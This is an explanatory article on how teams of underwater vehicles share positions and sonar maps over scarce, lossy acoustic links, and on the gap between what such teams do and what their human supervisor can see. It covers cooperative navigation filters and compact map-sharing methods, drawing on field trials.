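# How teams of underwater vehicles coordinate over scarce acoustic links, and what their human supervisors can know

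## Underwater vehicle teams and the acoustic links they depend on

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an uncrewed, untethered submersible that steers itself. Oceanographers use AUVs to map the seabed, follow plumes and work under ice; offshore companies use them to inspect pipelines, and navies use them to look for mines. Most have a propeller. An underwater glider instead changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn part of that vertical motion into forward travel. Gliders are slow, but they use so little energy that they can stay at sea for months.

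Several vehicles can cover more water than one and observe the same thing from different places, provided they share their positions, maps, target tracks and tasks. Underwater, they do this with acoustic modems, which send and receive data as sound. A gateway (a buoy, a surface vessel or a ship) passes messages between the underwater acoustic network and radio or satellite. The supervisor is the human who is responsible for the team and, through the gateway, can see its reports, approve its actions or order it to stop. While the vehicles are submerged, everything the supervisor learns comes over the same limited acoustic links that they use to coordinate, so the two uses compete for capacity. A team built to keep working when messages fail can therefore make decisions, perhaps sensible ones, about things no human has seen yet.

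### What water does to a signal

Radio and light carry far more data than sound, but water absorbs both. Radio waves at about 10 kHz travel only a few metres, according to Li, Chitre and Stojanovic (2025) in *Underwater acoustic communications*. Blue-green light, which water absorbs least, travels no more than about 100 m, depending on how clear the water is. GPS uses radio signals, so a submerged vehicle can't get a satellite fix. Instead it uses dead reckoning, which estimates its position from its measured speed and heading, with an error that grows over time. The vehicle can surface for a fix, but this uses significant energy and mission time, according to Fernandes, Sahoo and Kothari (2023) in *Cooperative Localization for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*. In many cases surfacing is also dangerous or impractical, as Paull, Seto and Leonard note in *Decentralized Cooperative Trajectory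 Estimation for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*.

Sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres underwater. Its speed is about 1,500 m/s, so a message takes one second to cover 1.5 km, and a question and its answer take two, not counting the time each modem spends transmitting. The data rate is a harder limit than the delay. Seawater absorbs high frequencies more strongly than low ones, so a long link has only a narrow band of low frequencies available. Li and colleagues estimate that the usable bandwidth is about 10 kHz over 10 km but only about 1 kHz over 100 km.

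Engineers summarize this as a limit on range multiplied by data rate. Walls and Eustice (2014), in *An Origin State Method for Communication Constrained Cooperative Localization with Robustness to Packet Loss*, put the upper bound at 40 km·kbps (kilometres times kilobits per second), which would allow 40 kbps at 1 km or 4 kbps at 10 km. Salehi, Song and Shen, in *Hybrid Infrastructure for Autonomous Underwater Operations*, assume 20 km·kbps as a realistic figure for commercial equipment. Fernandes and colleagues cite 64 kbps over 300 m as a recent advance, which is about 19 km·kbps.

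Working teams get much less than any of these figures. Walls and Eustice put the rate of real vehicle networks at around 100 bits per second. The rate is low because vehicles have to share the channel, and because designers who value reliability over speed choose slow, robust signalling with pauses for echoes to die out. Newer hardware does not necessarily raise it. Durrant, Meyers and colleagues (2025), in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research*, report that the modems on their AUVs send 30 bytes every four seconds, or 60 bits per second.

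Packet loss, the share of transmitted messages that a given receiver fails to decode, is commonly 20 to 50% or more according to Paull and colleagues, and often above 50% according to Walls and Eustice. Distance affects packet loss but does not reliably predict it for a particular link. In the shallow-water trials that Walls and Eustice (2015) describe in *An Architecture for Cooperative Localization in Underwater Acoustic Networks*, two AUVs and a ship stayed within 500 m of one another, but reception ranged from 37% to 87% depending on which vessel was sending and which was receiving.

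The same link can also work better in one direction than the other. *System Architecture and Communication Infrastructure for the RoboVaaS project* (2022) gives delivery rates between the project's mobile craft and fixed nodes. At 75 to 100 m, 74% of packets from the craft reached the nodes, and 53% of packets from the nodes reached the craft. Between 100 and 300 m, the rates fell to 17–40% from the craft and 0–17% from the nodes. If the craft had been a gateway and the nodes a team of vehicles, orders would have arrived more often than reports. If the asymmetry were reversed, a supervisor could receive reports from a team that was not receiving the order to stop.

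Salehi and colleagues propose shortening the acoustic part of the path. A small uncrewed surface vehicle trails about 50 m from each AUV and relays its messages by radio to the surface vehicle above the next AUV. By their calculation, a 20-kilobit packet between AUVs 5 km apart then takes 1.5 seconds instead of 8.3. Their evidence is calculation and network simulation, with no trial at sea. The scheme also puts a visible craft above every AUV, which defeats the purpose of some naval missions, and it cannot work under ice.

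### Taking turns, and not knowing who received what

Most underwater modems are half-duplex, meaning they cannot receive while they transmit, and two transmissions that reach a receiver together usually corrupt each other. The common remedy is time-division multiple access (TDMA), in which each vehicle transmits only in its own time slot. The vehicles follow a schedule set before the dive, using synchronized clocks. Li and colleagues note that half-duplex modems and long delays both favour TDMA over the alternatives. However, each vehicle added to the team needs its own slot, so the others wait longer between turns.

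A vehicle normally broadcasts during its slot, which makes efficient use of the slow channel because one transmission can serve every teammate in range. Receivers do not acknowledge the message immediately, since their replies would use up more slots, so the sender does not know who decoded it. A vehicle can confirm what it has received by adding a few bits to its next packet, as in the scheme of Paull and colleagues, but that packet may also be lost. Two vehicles can then hold different information without either being able to tell.

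### Who coordinates, and the supervision gap

In centralized coordination, one computer, usually aboard a ship or ashore, collects reports from all the vehicles and sends each one instructions. In leader-based coordination, one vehicle in the water directs the others. In decentralized coordination, each vehicle makes its own decisions based on what it has sensed and received, following rules the whole team shares.

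A current leader-based example is the fleet that Durrant and colleagues tested in lakes and reservoirs in Utah. They call it centralized because one vehicle starts every exchange. The leader requests a status update from each of two AUVs in turn, waiting up to four seconds for an answer before moving on. A human operator follows the mission through a fixed acoustic beacon and a display. The operator can see each vehicle's status, but the only command available is to abort. The developers plan to add others, such as surfacing and loitering.

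Ramesh, Mann and Stumpf (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture*, favour decentralized control under water because it has no single point of failure and tolerates sparse, late and broken communication. Both are good reasons, but when no single vehicle holds the team's whole plan, the supervisor cannot read it from any one place.

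Even the vehicles may not agree on the plan, because low data rates and long delays fragment the beliefs a team is supposed to share, according to Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots*. The supervisor receives even less information over the same channel. *CAPTURE* (Murphy, Walls and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that sends images and sensor data to the surface in gradually improving previews. According to the paper, most vehicles instead send only a small, fixed set of data, such as position, depth, heading and battery life, which was adequate when the operator only had to decide whether to abort a single vehicle's mission. This practice works less well when several vehicles pursue loosely defined goals and revise their plans on the way.

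The supervision gap is the difference between the team's current beliefs, plan and actions and the latest ones the supervisor has seen or approved. Suppose two AUVs swap search areas because one has detected something on sonar. Until a report of the swap gets through, the supervisor's display shows the old areas, and an instruction based on it may go to the wrong vehicle even though nothing has malfunctioned. The gap differs from delay because it depends on what has changed since the last report. An old report still describes the plan fairly if the team is following it, but a report one minute old can be badly wrong if the vehicles have just changed the plan.

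### A team of four

A simple example shows how quickly such a gap can open. Suppose four AUVs moving at 1.5 m/s and one surface gateway share a one-minute TDMA cycle of five 12-second slots, and each broadcasts one 64-byte packet per cycle. Each link loses half its packets on average, and losses are independent across links and cycles.

A 64-byte packet is 512 bits, so each member of the team sends about 8.5 bits per second on average. At 100 bits per second, the packet takes just over five seconds to transmit. That leaves nearly seven seconds before the next vehicle's slot, enough for the sound to travel about 10 km. In the real network of Walls and Eustice, two AUVs and a ship followed a similar fixed TDMA schedule, each broadcasting its state and navigation data roughly once a minute. Their navigation packets held three 64-byte frames, so each vehicle in the example team, which has two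 more members, sends somewhat less data.

Durrant and colleagues' uncompressed status message takes 28 bytes for position, orientation, depth and a few status flags. A message like that would leave 36 of the 64 bytes for everything else the vehicle has to send about maps, targets, tasks and intentions. At 8.5 bits per second, an uncompressed two-megabyte photograph would take almost 23 days to send, even with no losses.

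Each broadcast has four possible receivers. The chance that all four decode it is one in sixteen, and the chance that none does is the same. Seven times in eight, then, a broadcast leaves some members of the team informed and others not. The gateway fares no better than the AUVs. On average it decodes a report from a given AUV every two minutes, but the intervals vary:

| Consecutive reports lost from one AUV | Chance of losing that many in a row | Distance the AUV covers meanwhile |
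|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 90 m |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 180 m |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 450 m |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 900 m |
| 20 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.8 km |

The last two rows of the example are too optimistic about long silences, even though its loss rate of one half is worse than the best links achieve. Real losses come in bursts. Li and colleagues list tides, bubble clouds, noise from passing ships, and wind and rain on the surface among the causes of outages that can last several tens of minutes, if not hours. A change in the weather can therefore cause a twenty-minute silence, which is a one-in-a-million event in the example. Real links are also not independent, since a ship passing near the gateway can drown out all four AUVs at once. Any gap that appears under the example's assumptions should be wider in the ocean.

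### Why navies want such teams

Navies have paid for much of this work. According to *Underwater Acoustic Networking Techniques*, the defence ministries of Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden funded RACUN, a research project on underwater acoustic networks, under a European programme for uncrewed systems in mine countermeasures and other naval uses. The US Naval Sea Systems Command funded the fleet in Utah.

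Submarine tracking gains the most from having several vehicles in different places. A vehicle that only listens usually measures the direction of a sound but not the distance to its source. Two well-separated vehicles can locate the source by combining their directions. Tracking also suffers the most from old information, because a submarine at 5 m/s (about ten knots) moves 300 m between two packets from the same AUV in the example team and may turn at any time.

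The main reasons to use a team of AUVs for mine search are safety and speed. Several vehicles can divide a suspect area between them while the ship and its crew stay outside it, and one vehicle can use a better sensor to inspect an object that another has found. Mines on the seabed stay where they are, so a team can often wait for a human to judge a contact, provided the vehicles' position estimates are accurate enough for them to find it again.

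Seabed cables and pipelines run for hundreds or thousands of kilometres, far more than patrol ships can watch continuously. Vehicles spread along a route could inspect it in sections and listen for ships that slow down or drag an anchor above it. Their most urgent messages would be alarms sent out of the water, which are of little use if they reach the gateway after the ship has gone.

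## How vehicles find their positions from one another's signals

A mine contact or a cable alarm is of little use without a position, and an AUV needs a good estimate of its own position to report where the contact or alarm is. In cooperative navigation, vehicles limit their dead-reckoning error by measuring their distances from one another and exchanging position estimates. The supervisor sees only these estimates, and so cannot tell from the display whether they are accurate or the whole team shares an error.

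### Dead reckoning and ranging

A pressure sensor measures depth well, which leaves horizontal position as the problem. At each time step, an AUV adds the distance it has just travelled to its previous estimate:

new north = old north + v cos θ Δt

new east = old east + v sin θ Δt

Here v is the speed, θ the heading and Δt the length of the time step.

The accuracy of the position estimate depends heavily on how the vehicle measures speed. A Doppler velocity log (DVL) bounces sound off the seabed to measure speed over the ground. Combined with a good inertial navigation system, it can keep the error to about 0.1% of the distance travelled, according to Fenucci, Sitbon and colleagues (2022) in *Ad hoc Acoustic Network Aided Localization for micro-AUVs*. But a DVL has to be within a few hundred metres of the seabed, and it needs power and space that the smallest AUVs lack. Those vehicles infer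 their speed from the propeller's rotation, which gives speed through the water and misses any current. A current of 0.2 m/s would carry such a vehicle 720 m in an hour without changing its estimated position. Fenucci and colleagues put the error of these simple systems at up to 20% of the distance travelled through the water.

A measured distance to a vehicle with a better position estimate can limit this error. In one-way travel-time ranging, all the vehicles set their clocks to GPS time before they dive. The receiver subtracts the time a message was sent from the time it arrived, then multiplies the difference by the speed of sound. One broadcast lets every vehicle that decodes it calculate its distance from the sender.

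The method depends on the clocks. An error of 1 ms changes the distance by 1.5 m, and it shifts every distance from that sender in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. The clocks that Walls and Eustice used drifted by about 1 ms in 14 hours. They cite a chip-scale atomic clock, on the market by 2013, with a specified drift of less than 1 ms in 5,000 hours. (Synchronized clocks also help investigators to line up the vehicles' logs after a mission.)

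Two-way ranging doesn't require synchronized clocks, but it takes more messages. One vehicle sends a request, another replies after a known delay, and the first subtracts that delay from the total time and halves the result to get the one-way travel time. Cömertpay, Bauch and colleagues tested a three-message version among an AUV, two gateway buoys and a node on the seabed at REPMUS 2024, a naval exercise off Portugal (*Collaborative Relative Positioning in Underwater Environments Using Acoustic Communication and Two-Way Ranging*). Collecting a full set of distances took about two minutes, long enough for an AUV moving at 1.5 m/s to travel 180 m. The distances between the calculated positions were wrong by 7.83 m on average, although the researchers had to simulate one of the six links.

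Both methods also need the speed of sound. During the exercise it was between 1,505 and 1,517 m/s, so a vehicle that assumed the usual 1,500 m/s would have underestimated a distance of 1 km by up to 11 m. If the receiver times an echo from the surface or the seabed instead of the direct signal, it overestimates the distance.

### The filter update

The receiver uses the two vehicles' depths to convert the slanting distance into a horizontal one. It then applies a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a measurement according to how uncertain each is. Because distance is not a linear function of position, most AUVs use an approximate version, the extended Kalman filter. The filter uses the receiver's estimated position and the sender's reported position to predict the distance between them, compares this with the measured distance, and moves the receiver's estimate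 partway toward a position that matches the measurement.

Along the line between the two vehicles, the fraction is K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the receiver's estimate and R is the variance of the measurement, including the uncertainty of the sender's position. The receiver's new variance is (1 − K)P.

Suppose P is 100 m² (a standard deviation of 10 m), R is 25 m², and the measured distance is 10 m shorter than predicted. Then K is 0.8, so the filter moves the receiver's estimate 8 m toward the sender, and the variance falls to 20 m².

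A single distance measurement corrects a vehicle's position estimate only along the line between it and the reference vehicle. The sideways error remains until the vehicle gets a distance from another direction, so the reference vehicle's route matters. In one of Walls and Eustice's trials, the reference AUV kept crossing the other's path, and the estimate closely matched one based on three fixed beacons. In another, it followed the other AUV along the same north–south lines, and the east–west error was noticeably less well controlled.

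### Surface vehicles, leaders and equals

A surface vehicle always has GPS, and Fernandes and colleagues find that this arrangement gives the lowest position errors. However, it requires an extra vehicle, which is exposed to waves and shipping and has a long acoustic path to a deep AUV.

In October 2019, Fenucci and colleagues tested surface support for an AUV in Croatia's Zadar Channel. The AUV was about a metre long, weighed less than 12 kg, and had neither a DVL nor an inertial navigation system. It ran back and forth across the channel at a depth of 5 m while three similar, smaller AUVs at the surface served as references. Whenever the wind or current carried a surface vehicle more than 75 m from its assigned point, it dived and swam back. The vehicles used two-way ranging without synchronized clocks.

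A mechanical fault set one surface AUV adrift and another was out of range for much of the mission, so the submerged vehicle depended on a single reference for about an hour. For the return leg, the researchers switched their onshore monitoring station from listening to ranging, and the submerged vehicle began using it without any reconfiguration.

After 9.5 km and 3 hours 20 minutes, the AUV surfaced 25 m from its estimated position, an error of 0.27% of the distance travelled. Dead reckoning alone, reconstructed from the same data, would have given an error of 675 m, or about 7%. This is a large improvement for a cheap vehicle, though a bigger AUV with a DVL and a good inertial system might have done as well alone. The researchers could check the position only when the AUV surfaced, so they don't know how large the error became during the hour with one reference. The benefit depends on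 how long the mission is. On a ten-minute run earlier in the week, dead reckoning was wrong by 7 m and the cooperative estimate by 6 m.

A better-equipped underwater leader can do the same job without revealing the team's location, and it is closer to the vehicles it helps. However, the leader's position error grows between GPS fixes, and the followers cannot reduce their own errors below the leader's without another source of information.

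*Cooperative Navigation of AUVs Via Acoustic Communication Networking* (Allotta, Caiti and colleagues, 2016) describes a leader with an acoustic array that measures direction as well as distance. The leader calculates a follower's position and sends it over the modem. The follower combines that position with its own estimate and sends back the result, which the leader uses to correct its own estimate again. Using recordings from a 2013 NATO trial and a 2014 workshop in Croatia, the researchers calculated errors of a few metres.

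In a team of equals, no vehicle has to give up its mission to act as a guide. But measuring distances between submerged vehicles can only slow the growth of the team's position error. As Cömertpay and colleagues note, these distances determine the team's shape but not its location or orientation, and they are the same for the shape and its mirror image. To limit the error, at least one vehicle must get a position from outside the team, for instance by surfacing for GPS. Teams of equals also have the most difficulty tracking where their information came from.

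### Double counting and covariance intersection

Suppose vehicle A has a position estimate with a variance of 100 m² and sends it to B. B has no information to add and later sends the estimate back. If A treats it as independent, the usual rule for combining two estimates gives

1 / (1/100 + 1/100) = 50 m².

A's position estimate is no better than before, but its stated variance has halved. This is double counting, and it gets worse each time the information returns to A. The table shows the effect on the next real measurement, which has a variance of 100 m² and differs from A's estimate by 10 m.

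| Times the estimate has returned | Stated variance | Stated standard deviation | Correction from the new measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 m² | 10 m | 5 m |
| 1 | 50 m² | 7.1 m | 3.3 m |
| 4 | 20 m² | 4.5 m | 1.7 m |
| 9 | 10 m² | 3.2 m | 0.9 m |

Because of this false confidence, A's filter gives little weight to measurements that could have corrected its position estimate. The false confidence also misleads a supervisor whose display draws a circle of uncertainty around each vehicle, because A's circle is too small.

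Shared errors are harder to spot in practice. Two followers that measure their distances to the same leader both inherit the leader's error, so their estimates are no longer independent, even if they have never exchanged a message. Successive distance measurements from one leader also share part of its error. Simple filters that treat every distance as independent need few bits and tolerate packet loss, but Walls and Eustice warn that these filters can become overconfident.

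An exact solution tracks every correlation between the vehicles' errors. *Resilient and Consistent Multirobot Cooperative Localization with Covariance Intersection* (Chang, Chen and Mehta, 2021) points out that the classic version needs all the robots to communicate after every observation, and that one failed message breaks its guarantee. In the example team, only one broadcast in sixteen reaches every receiver.

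Covariance intersection avoids this bookkeeping. It combines two estimates, x₁ and x₂, with covariances P₁ and P₂, without needing to know how their errors are related:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and a common choice is the value that minimizes the determinant of P. Because the two weights add up to one, the same information cannot count twice. When A's estimate returns from B, both variances are 100 m², and the combined variance correctly remains 100 m² for any ω.

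Because the method is conservative, it would also give 100 m² if B's estimate were really independent, when the right answer is 50 m². With a single coordinate, the best it can do is keep the more certain of the two estimates.

Covariance intersection does better when the two estimates are accurate in different directions. Suppose one has a variance of 4 m² north–south and 100 m² east–west, and the other has the reverse. The combined estimate then has a variance of 7.7 m² in both directions. This is far below 100 m², but twice the 3.8 m² that would be correct if the estimates were independent.

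Chang and colleagues reduce the drawback of covariance intersection by using it only when a robot receives another's estimate. Each robot estimates the whole team's positions and uses an ordinary filter for its own measurements. In experiments on simulated and recorded data, the accuracy was comparable to that of a centralized filter. The work concerned robots in general rather than AUVs. Earlier versions of covariance intersection for cooperative navigation needed a direction with each distance, according to Walls and Eustice, and most AUVs can measure only the distance.

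### The origin state method

Walls and Eustice published an exact alternative in 2014 for teams in which position information flows one way, from a server vehicle to its clients. The benchmark is a centralized filter with immediate access to every measurement made by the server and one client. To match it, the client needs information on how the server's position errors at successive broadcasts are related. The server could send its entire history each time, but the message would keep growing. It could send only the changes since the last broadcast, but if one packet were lost, the client could no longer reconstruct the history.

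Each packet links the server's current position to an earlier one, the origin, that the client should already have. The packet contains the joint probability distribution of the two positions: both estimates, their uncertainties and the correlation between them. For two horizontal positions, this takes only 14 numbers, plus labels to identify the broadcasts, and fits into 60 bytes however long the mission has lasted.

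Suppose a client receives the first and third packets after the origin but misses the second. For simplicity, assume the server moves in a straight line by dead reckoning. The first packet gives the server's distance from the origin as 90 m, with a variance of 1 m², and the third gives it as 270 m, with a variance of 3 m². The client can subtract to find that the server moved 180 m between the first and third broadcasts, with a variance of 2 m². The client doesn't need the server's position at the second broadcast, because it measured no distance then.

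The full method does the same in two dimensions and allows for GPS fixes along the way. It uses the information matrix Λ, the inverse of the covariance matrix. Each server position depends on earlier ones only through the position just before it, so Λ has non-zero blocks only on its diagonal and between consecutive positions. All the server's information since the first packet therefore affects only a few blocks.

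Let 0 stand for the origin, 1 for the first broadcast and 3 for the third, and let M be the matrix in the new packet. The client already has Λ₀₀ and Λ₀₁, and it requires that removing position 1 from the rebuilt chain give exactly M. That yields the missing blocks:

Λ₁₁ = Λ₁₀(Λ₀₀ − M₀₀)⁻¹Λ₀₁

Λ₁₃ = −Λ₁₁Λ₀₁⁻¹M₀₃

Λ₃₃ = M₃₃ + Λ₃₁Λ₁₁⁻¹Λ₁₃

Similar equations give the position estimates, with a few more terms for clients that have received several packets. The rebuilt history is the server's own history with the missed positions averaged out. This averaging is exact for the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions that the method assumes.

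The client then adds its own measurements and the measured distances. It now has everything the centralized filter could use to estimate the client's position, so the two estimates agree whenever a packet arrives. Between packets they can differ, because the centralized filter already has server measurements that the client won't receive until the next broadcast.

The server has to change the origin from time to time, because new measurements eventually add almost no information about such an old position, and the difference Λ₀₀ − M₀₀ becomes too small to invert reliably. The server then makes its previous broadcast position the new origin, without confirming which clients received that broadcast. For clients that missed it, each broadcast also includes a packet linking the old origin to the new one. A client that has missed more than this packet covers can request a recovery packet.

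Walls and Eustice tested the method in seven trials lasting more than 12 hours in total, with one AUV as the server and another AUV and a ship as clients. The server sent about 25 bits per second of navigation data, and the clients' reception rates ranged from 32 to 63%. The clients' estimates matched the centralized filter's to within a fraction of a millimetre, but the actual position errors were much larger and depended on the vehicles' routes. In the first trial, Walls and Eustice deliberately moved the origin more often than necessary to force recovery requests, and the clients needed four recovery packets. They needed none in the other 11 hours.

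The guarantee holds only if the server uses no information from its clients and does not correct its history by recognizing a place it has visited before, since that would link distant positions in the chain. The method therefore suits a team with a leader better than a team of equals. In a 2015 successor by Walls, Cunningham and Eustice, the server sends a chain of combined measurements instead. Fernandes and colleagues report that this version needs no shifting origin and lets vehicles that cannot measure their own motion join the network.

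### Late fixes and planned routes

More recent work deals with position fixes that arrive late. *Compressed delayed-information projection for underwater navigation under acoustic measurement latency* (Li, López-Benítez and colleagues, 2026) simulates fixes that reach an AUV 1.5 seconds after they were valid, about the time sound takes to travel 2.2 km. When the filter treated late fixes as current, the average error was 1.062 m. Rerunning the filter from the start of the mission, with each fix applied at the time it was valid, reduced the error to 0.451 m but took a lot of computing.

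The method stores a snapshot of the estimate from about the time of the fix and tracks how the vehicle's current error relates to the error in the snapshot. When the fix arrives, the filter compares it with the snapshot and applies a suitable share of the correction to the present position. In 154 paired simulations of a single vehicle, the error was 0.456 m, and the method used over 99% less computing time than a full rerun. In a separate set of simulations, the filter's uncertainty estimates failed the researchers' own calibration test, as did those of two more complete filters.

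Another approach is to plan routes so that good fixes will be available. *CONSORT* (Zhang, Bartholomew and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a main vehicle that must reach its goal with its position uncertainty below a set limit. A support vehicle, which has no destination of its own, might detour to a landmark, fix its position there and return to share it. The planner searches for both routes together on a hexagonal grid, then smooths them. With the limit set at half the uncertainty of a vehicle travelling alone, the planner solved 80% of 50 simulated scenarios, compared with 54% for the best of four alternatives.

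Because the planner runs before the mission, a supervisor could examine the routes and the predicted position uncertainty before approving them. But the planner assumes that the vehicles will exchange estimates on a fixed schedule, and it does not replan after a missed exchange. Real links lose packets, so the vehicles could follow the approved routes exactly and still arrive with more position uncertainty than the supervisor had accepted.

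### A wrong position that everyone shares

A covariance describes how far an estimate is likely to scatter around its average, but not whether the average itself is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues ran one plan 30 times in a marine simulator, the spread of the main vehicle's final position was 1.70 m, close to the predicted 1.80 m, but the final estimates were off by an average of 2.6 m along the direction of travel. Covariance intersection does not help here, because its guarantee holds only if the estimates it combines are right on average.

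In a team with a leader, such an error spreads to the followers. In the earlier filter example, a distance 10 m shorter than expected moved the receiver's estimate by 8 m. If the receiver's estimate had been correct and the sender's reported position wrong by 10 m, the filter would have moved the estimate 8 m away from the receiver's true position, even though the calculated variance would still have fallen from 100 to 20 m².

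Filters that reject or limit implausible corrections catch sudden errors better than slow ones. In the Croatian trial, no single correction could move the AUV's estimate by more than 10 m. But an unmeasured current of 0.1 m/s would shift a leader by only 6 m between broadcasts a minute apart, and by 360 m in an hour. Followers with poor dead reckoning would rely mostly on the leader's reports and drift with it. Fernandes and colleagues cite a simulation study of swarms of up to 150 vehicles that considered a related case, in which one vehicle with a high confidence rating passed wrong information to the rest. An adversary can deliberately cause the same kind of error by sending false ranges.

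If every position estimate is wrong by 300 m in the same direction, the calculated distances between vehicles still match the measured ones, so comparing them will not reveal the error. The supervisor sees a team in formation, with small circles of uncertainty and no disagreement, and may approve the inspection of a contact that is 300 m from its reported position. A GPS fix, a fixed beacon or a charted object on the seabed can reveal the error, as long as the information does not come through the leader. The supervisor could judge the positions better from the time since each vehicle's last independent fix than from how closely the vehicles agree.

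## How vehicles build a shared map from very few bytes

A vehicle can also correct its position estimate using an uncharted object on the seabed, if it passes the object twice. In simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), a vehicle maps its surroundings as it travels and makes this correction when it recognizes something it has already mapped. A team can do the same when different vehicles have seen the same object. This takes no ranging or synchronized clocks, and the vehicles need not be in the same place at the same time. But they must compare what they have seen, and a sonar image is far too large to send acoustically.

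### One map, then several

Most current systems store the map as a pose graph. Each node is a pose (the vehicle's position and heading at one moment), and each link is a measurement of how two poses are related. Dead reckoning links each pose to the next. When the sonar shows a scene that the vehicle passed earlier, the software aligns the two scans and links the two poses, which roboticists call a loop closure. A solver then looks for the set of poses X that best fits all the links, by minimizing

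Σ (zᵢ − fᵢ(X))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a measurement, fᵢ(X) is the value it should have if the poses are right, and σᵢ is the measurement's stated standard deviation. Suppose an AUV returns to a boulder after an hour, and dead reckoning puts the boulder 30 m from where it was first mapped. The loop closure removes most of this error, and the solver spreads the correction along the track, so everything the AUV mapped on the way moves too.

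Two vehicles start with separate maps, each in its own coordinates. To join the maps, the team must find a shift north, a shift east and a rotation. Even a one-degree error in the rotation moves an object 500 m away by almost 9 m. Vehicles that get GPS fixes before diving know roughly how their maps fit together. Without those fixes, any scene in one map might match any scene in the other. Georgia Tech's *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* points out that a single robot does not have this problem.

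### The byte budget

A raw image from an imaging sonar is about 250 kilobytes. In the example team, each AUV sends one 64-byte packet a minute, so one vehicle would need about 3,900 packets, or 65 hours, to send the image if no packets were lost.

A contact, meaning one detected object, can fit in six bytes. Its north and east coordinates take two bytes each, enough for 10 cm steps across 6.5 km, and its size and type take one byte each. Ten contacts fit in one packet, or six if the packet also carries the 28-byte status message.

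Several formats lie between these extremes. The average sizes below come from harbour recordings in three papers with overlapping authors: *DRACo-SLAM* by McConnell, Huang and colleagues (2022), *DRACo-SLAM2* by Huang, McConnell and colleagues (2025) and *Above and Below* by McConnell, Shariati and colleagues (2026).

| What the vehicle sends | Average size | Time for one AUV in the example team |
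|---|---|---|
| Raw sonar image | 250 kB | 65 hours |
| The same image as a JPEG | 9.4 kB | 2 hours 27 minutes |
| Coordinates of every pixel that shows an object | 1.8 kB | 28 minutes |
| The same pixels grouped into rectangles | 700 bytes | 11 minutes |
| Point cloud rounded to a 25 cm grid | 285 bytes | 5 minutes |
| Map of objects as rectangles | 170 bytes | 3 minutes |
| Scene descriptor | 16 bytes | 1 minute, with room to spare |

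At the example's loss rate of one half, a given receiver would wait about twice as long. A moving vehicle also keeps producing scans. In the 2026 recordings, the software added a pose every 5.5 seconds on average, and sending the rectangles for every pose would take about 120 times the capacity of an AUV in the example team. Standard methods for matching photographs do not help. One of them, KAZE, produced 14.5 kB of features per sonar image, more than a JPEG of the whole image.

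The smaller the message, the less the receiver can check for itself. With a contact list, it can compare positions, but it cannot tell whether an entry is a mine, a rock or noise, and it does not learn about objects that the sender's detector missed. With a point cloud, it can compare shapes, but not the strength of the echoes or any detail finer than the grid. A scene descriptor records only how many sonar returns lie at each distance. Because it omits direction, two quite different scenes can have the same descriptor, so it can suggest a match but not confirm one.

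### DRACo-SLAM

DRACo-SLAM uses the small messages to decide when a larger one is worth sending:

1. Each vehicle builds its own pose graph. At each new pose, it selects the sonar pixels that probably show solid objects.
2. It counts these returns by distance and broadcasts the counts as a scene descriptor, along with its pose.
3. A vehicle that receives the descriptor looks for similar ones among its own. If it finds one, it requests the point cloud.
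4. The receiver rejects pairs of scenes with too few points or clearly different layouts. For the rest, it searches for the shift and rotation that best align the two clouds, and keeps the result if at least 55% of the points have a neighbour within half a metre.
5. It tests the match for consistency with others, adds it to its pose graph and tells the team.
6. If a vehicle's past poses change significantly as a result, it sends them again.

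McConnell and colleagues recorded real sonar data with a small underwater robot at two sites in New York, then replayed several runs at once on one computer, simulating the messages between vehicles. Because they had no independent record of the true positions, they compared each vehicle's estimate of its teammates' tracks with the tracks those teammates had calculated alone, after aligning the two by hand. With two vehicles, the average difference was 2.63 m and the team sent 161 bits per second. With three, it was 1.44 m at 1,245 bits per second. Rounding the point clouds to a grid had cut the traffic by more than half but reduced accuracy by 0.7 m and 0.3 m, respectively.

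These rates are well below the 5,400 bits per second that the researchers cite for a long-range modem. But the four AUVs in the example team send only a combined 34 bits per second, about a fifth of what the two-vehicle system used. Scenes that look alike add traffic, because they prompt requests for point clouds that the receiver then rejects.

In a test with two vehicles that didn't re-send corrected poses, the average position difference rose from 1.9 to 7.3 m and the heading difference from 3.5 to 20 degrees. A supervisor who receives a map once and none of the later corrections has much the same problem as those vehicles.

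### Object maps and a surface partner

DRACo-SLAM2 replaces the scene descriptor with a map of objects. Each vehicle groups nearby sonar returns into objects and broadcasts the centre, length and breadth of a rectangle around each one. The receiver looks for an arrangement of objects in its own map that resembles the one it has received. For a pair of objects in each map, it scores the similarity as

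u = exp(−4|w − w′| − |l − l′| − |b − b′|)

where w is the distance between the two objects, l and b are the length and breadth of one of them, and the primes mark the other map. It chooses the pairing with the highest total score, which gives a rough shift and rotation. It then requests the relevant point clouds and refines the alignment, accepting it only if more than 90% of the points overlap.

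Starting from a rough alignment made the fine alignment more than 20 times faster. In two simulated settings with three vehicles each, the position error was between 0.95 and 1.43 m. Huang and colleagues also replayed real harbour recordings with simulated communication, but could check the result only against a satellite image. The object map takes ten times as many bytes as the descriptor, but a human can read it, which is an advantage for supervision that the researchers do not discuss. A gateway that decoded the broadcast could plot the rectangles on a chart.

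The 2026 system adds a surface vessel, which uses lidar (laser ranging) to map docks, pilings and ships above the waterline. AUVs send the vessel their poses and compressed sonar returns, and the vessel matches the underwater shapes with those above. This requires structures that cross the surface, so the method suits harbours but not open seabed.

To test the system, the researchers recorded every run with one surface boat, which gave them accurate satellite positions for comparison. The boat carried a sonar on a pole when it stood in for an AUV. In three harbour settings, the full system's average errors ranged from 2.1 to 9.4 m, compared with 2.8 to 13.9 m for vehicles mapping alone. Simulated traffic for two AUVs was 950 to 3,380 bits per second, at least 28 times what the example team's four AUVs can send.

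Here the surface vessel holds the joint map and could send it to a supervisor by radio. Unless the vessel also sends corrections down to the AUVs, the supervisor would see more accurate positions than the ones the AUVs are using to steer.

### Sending a summary of the pose graph

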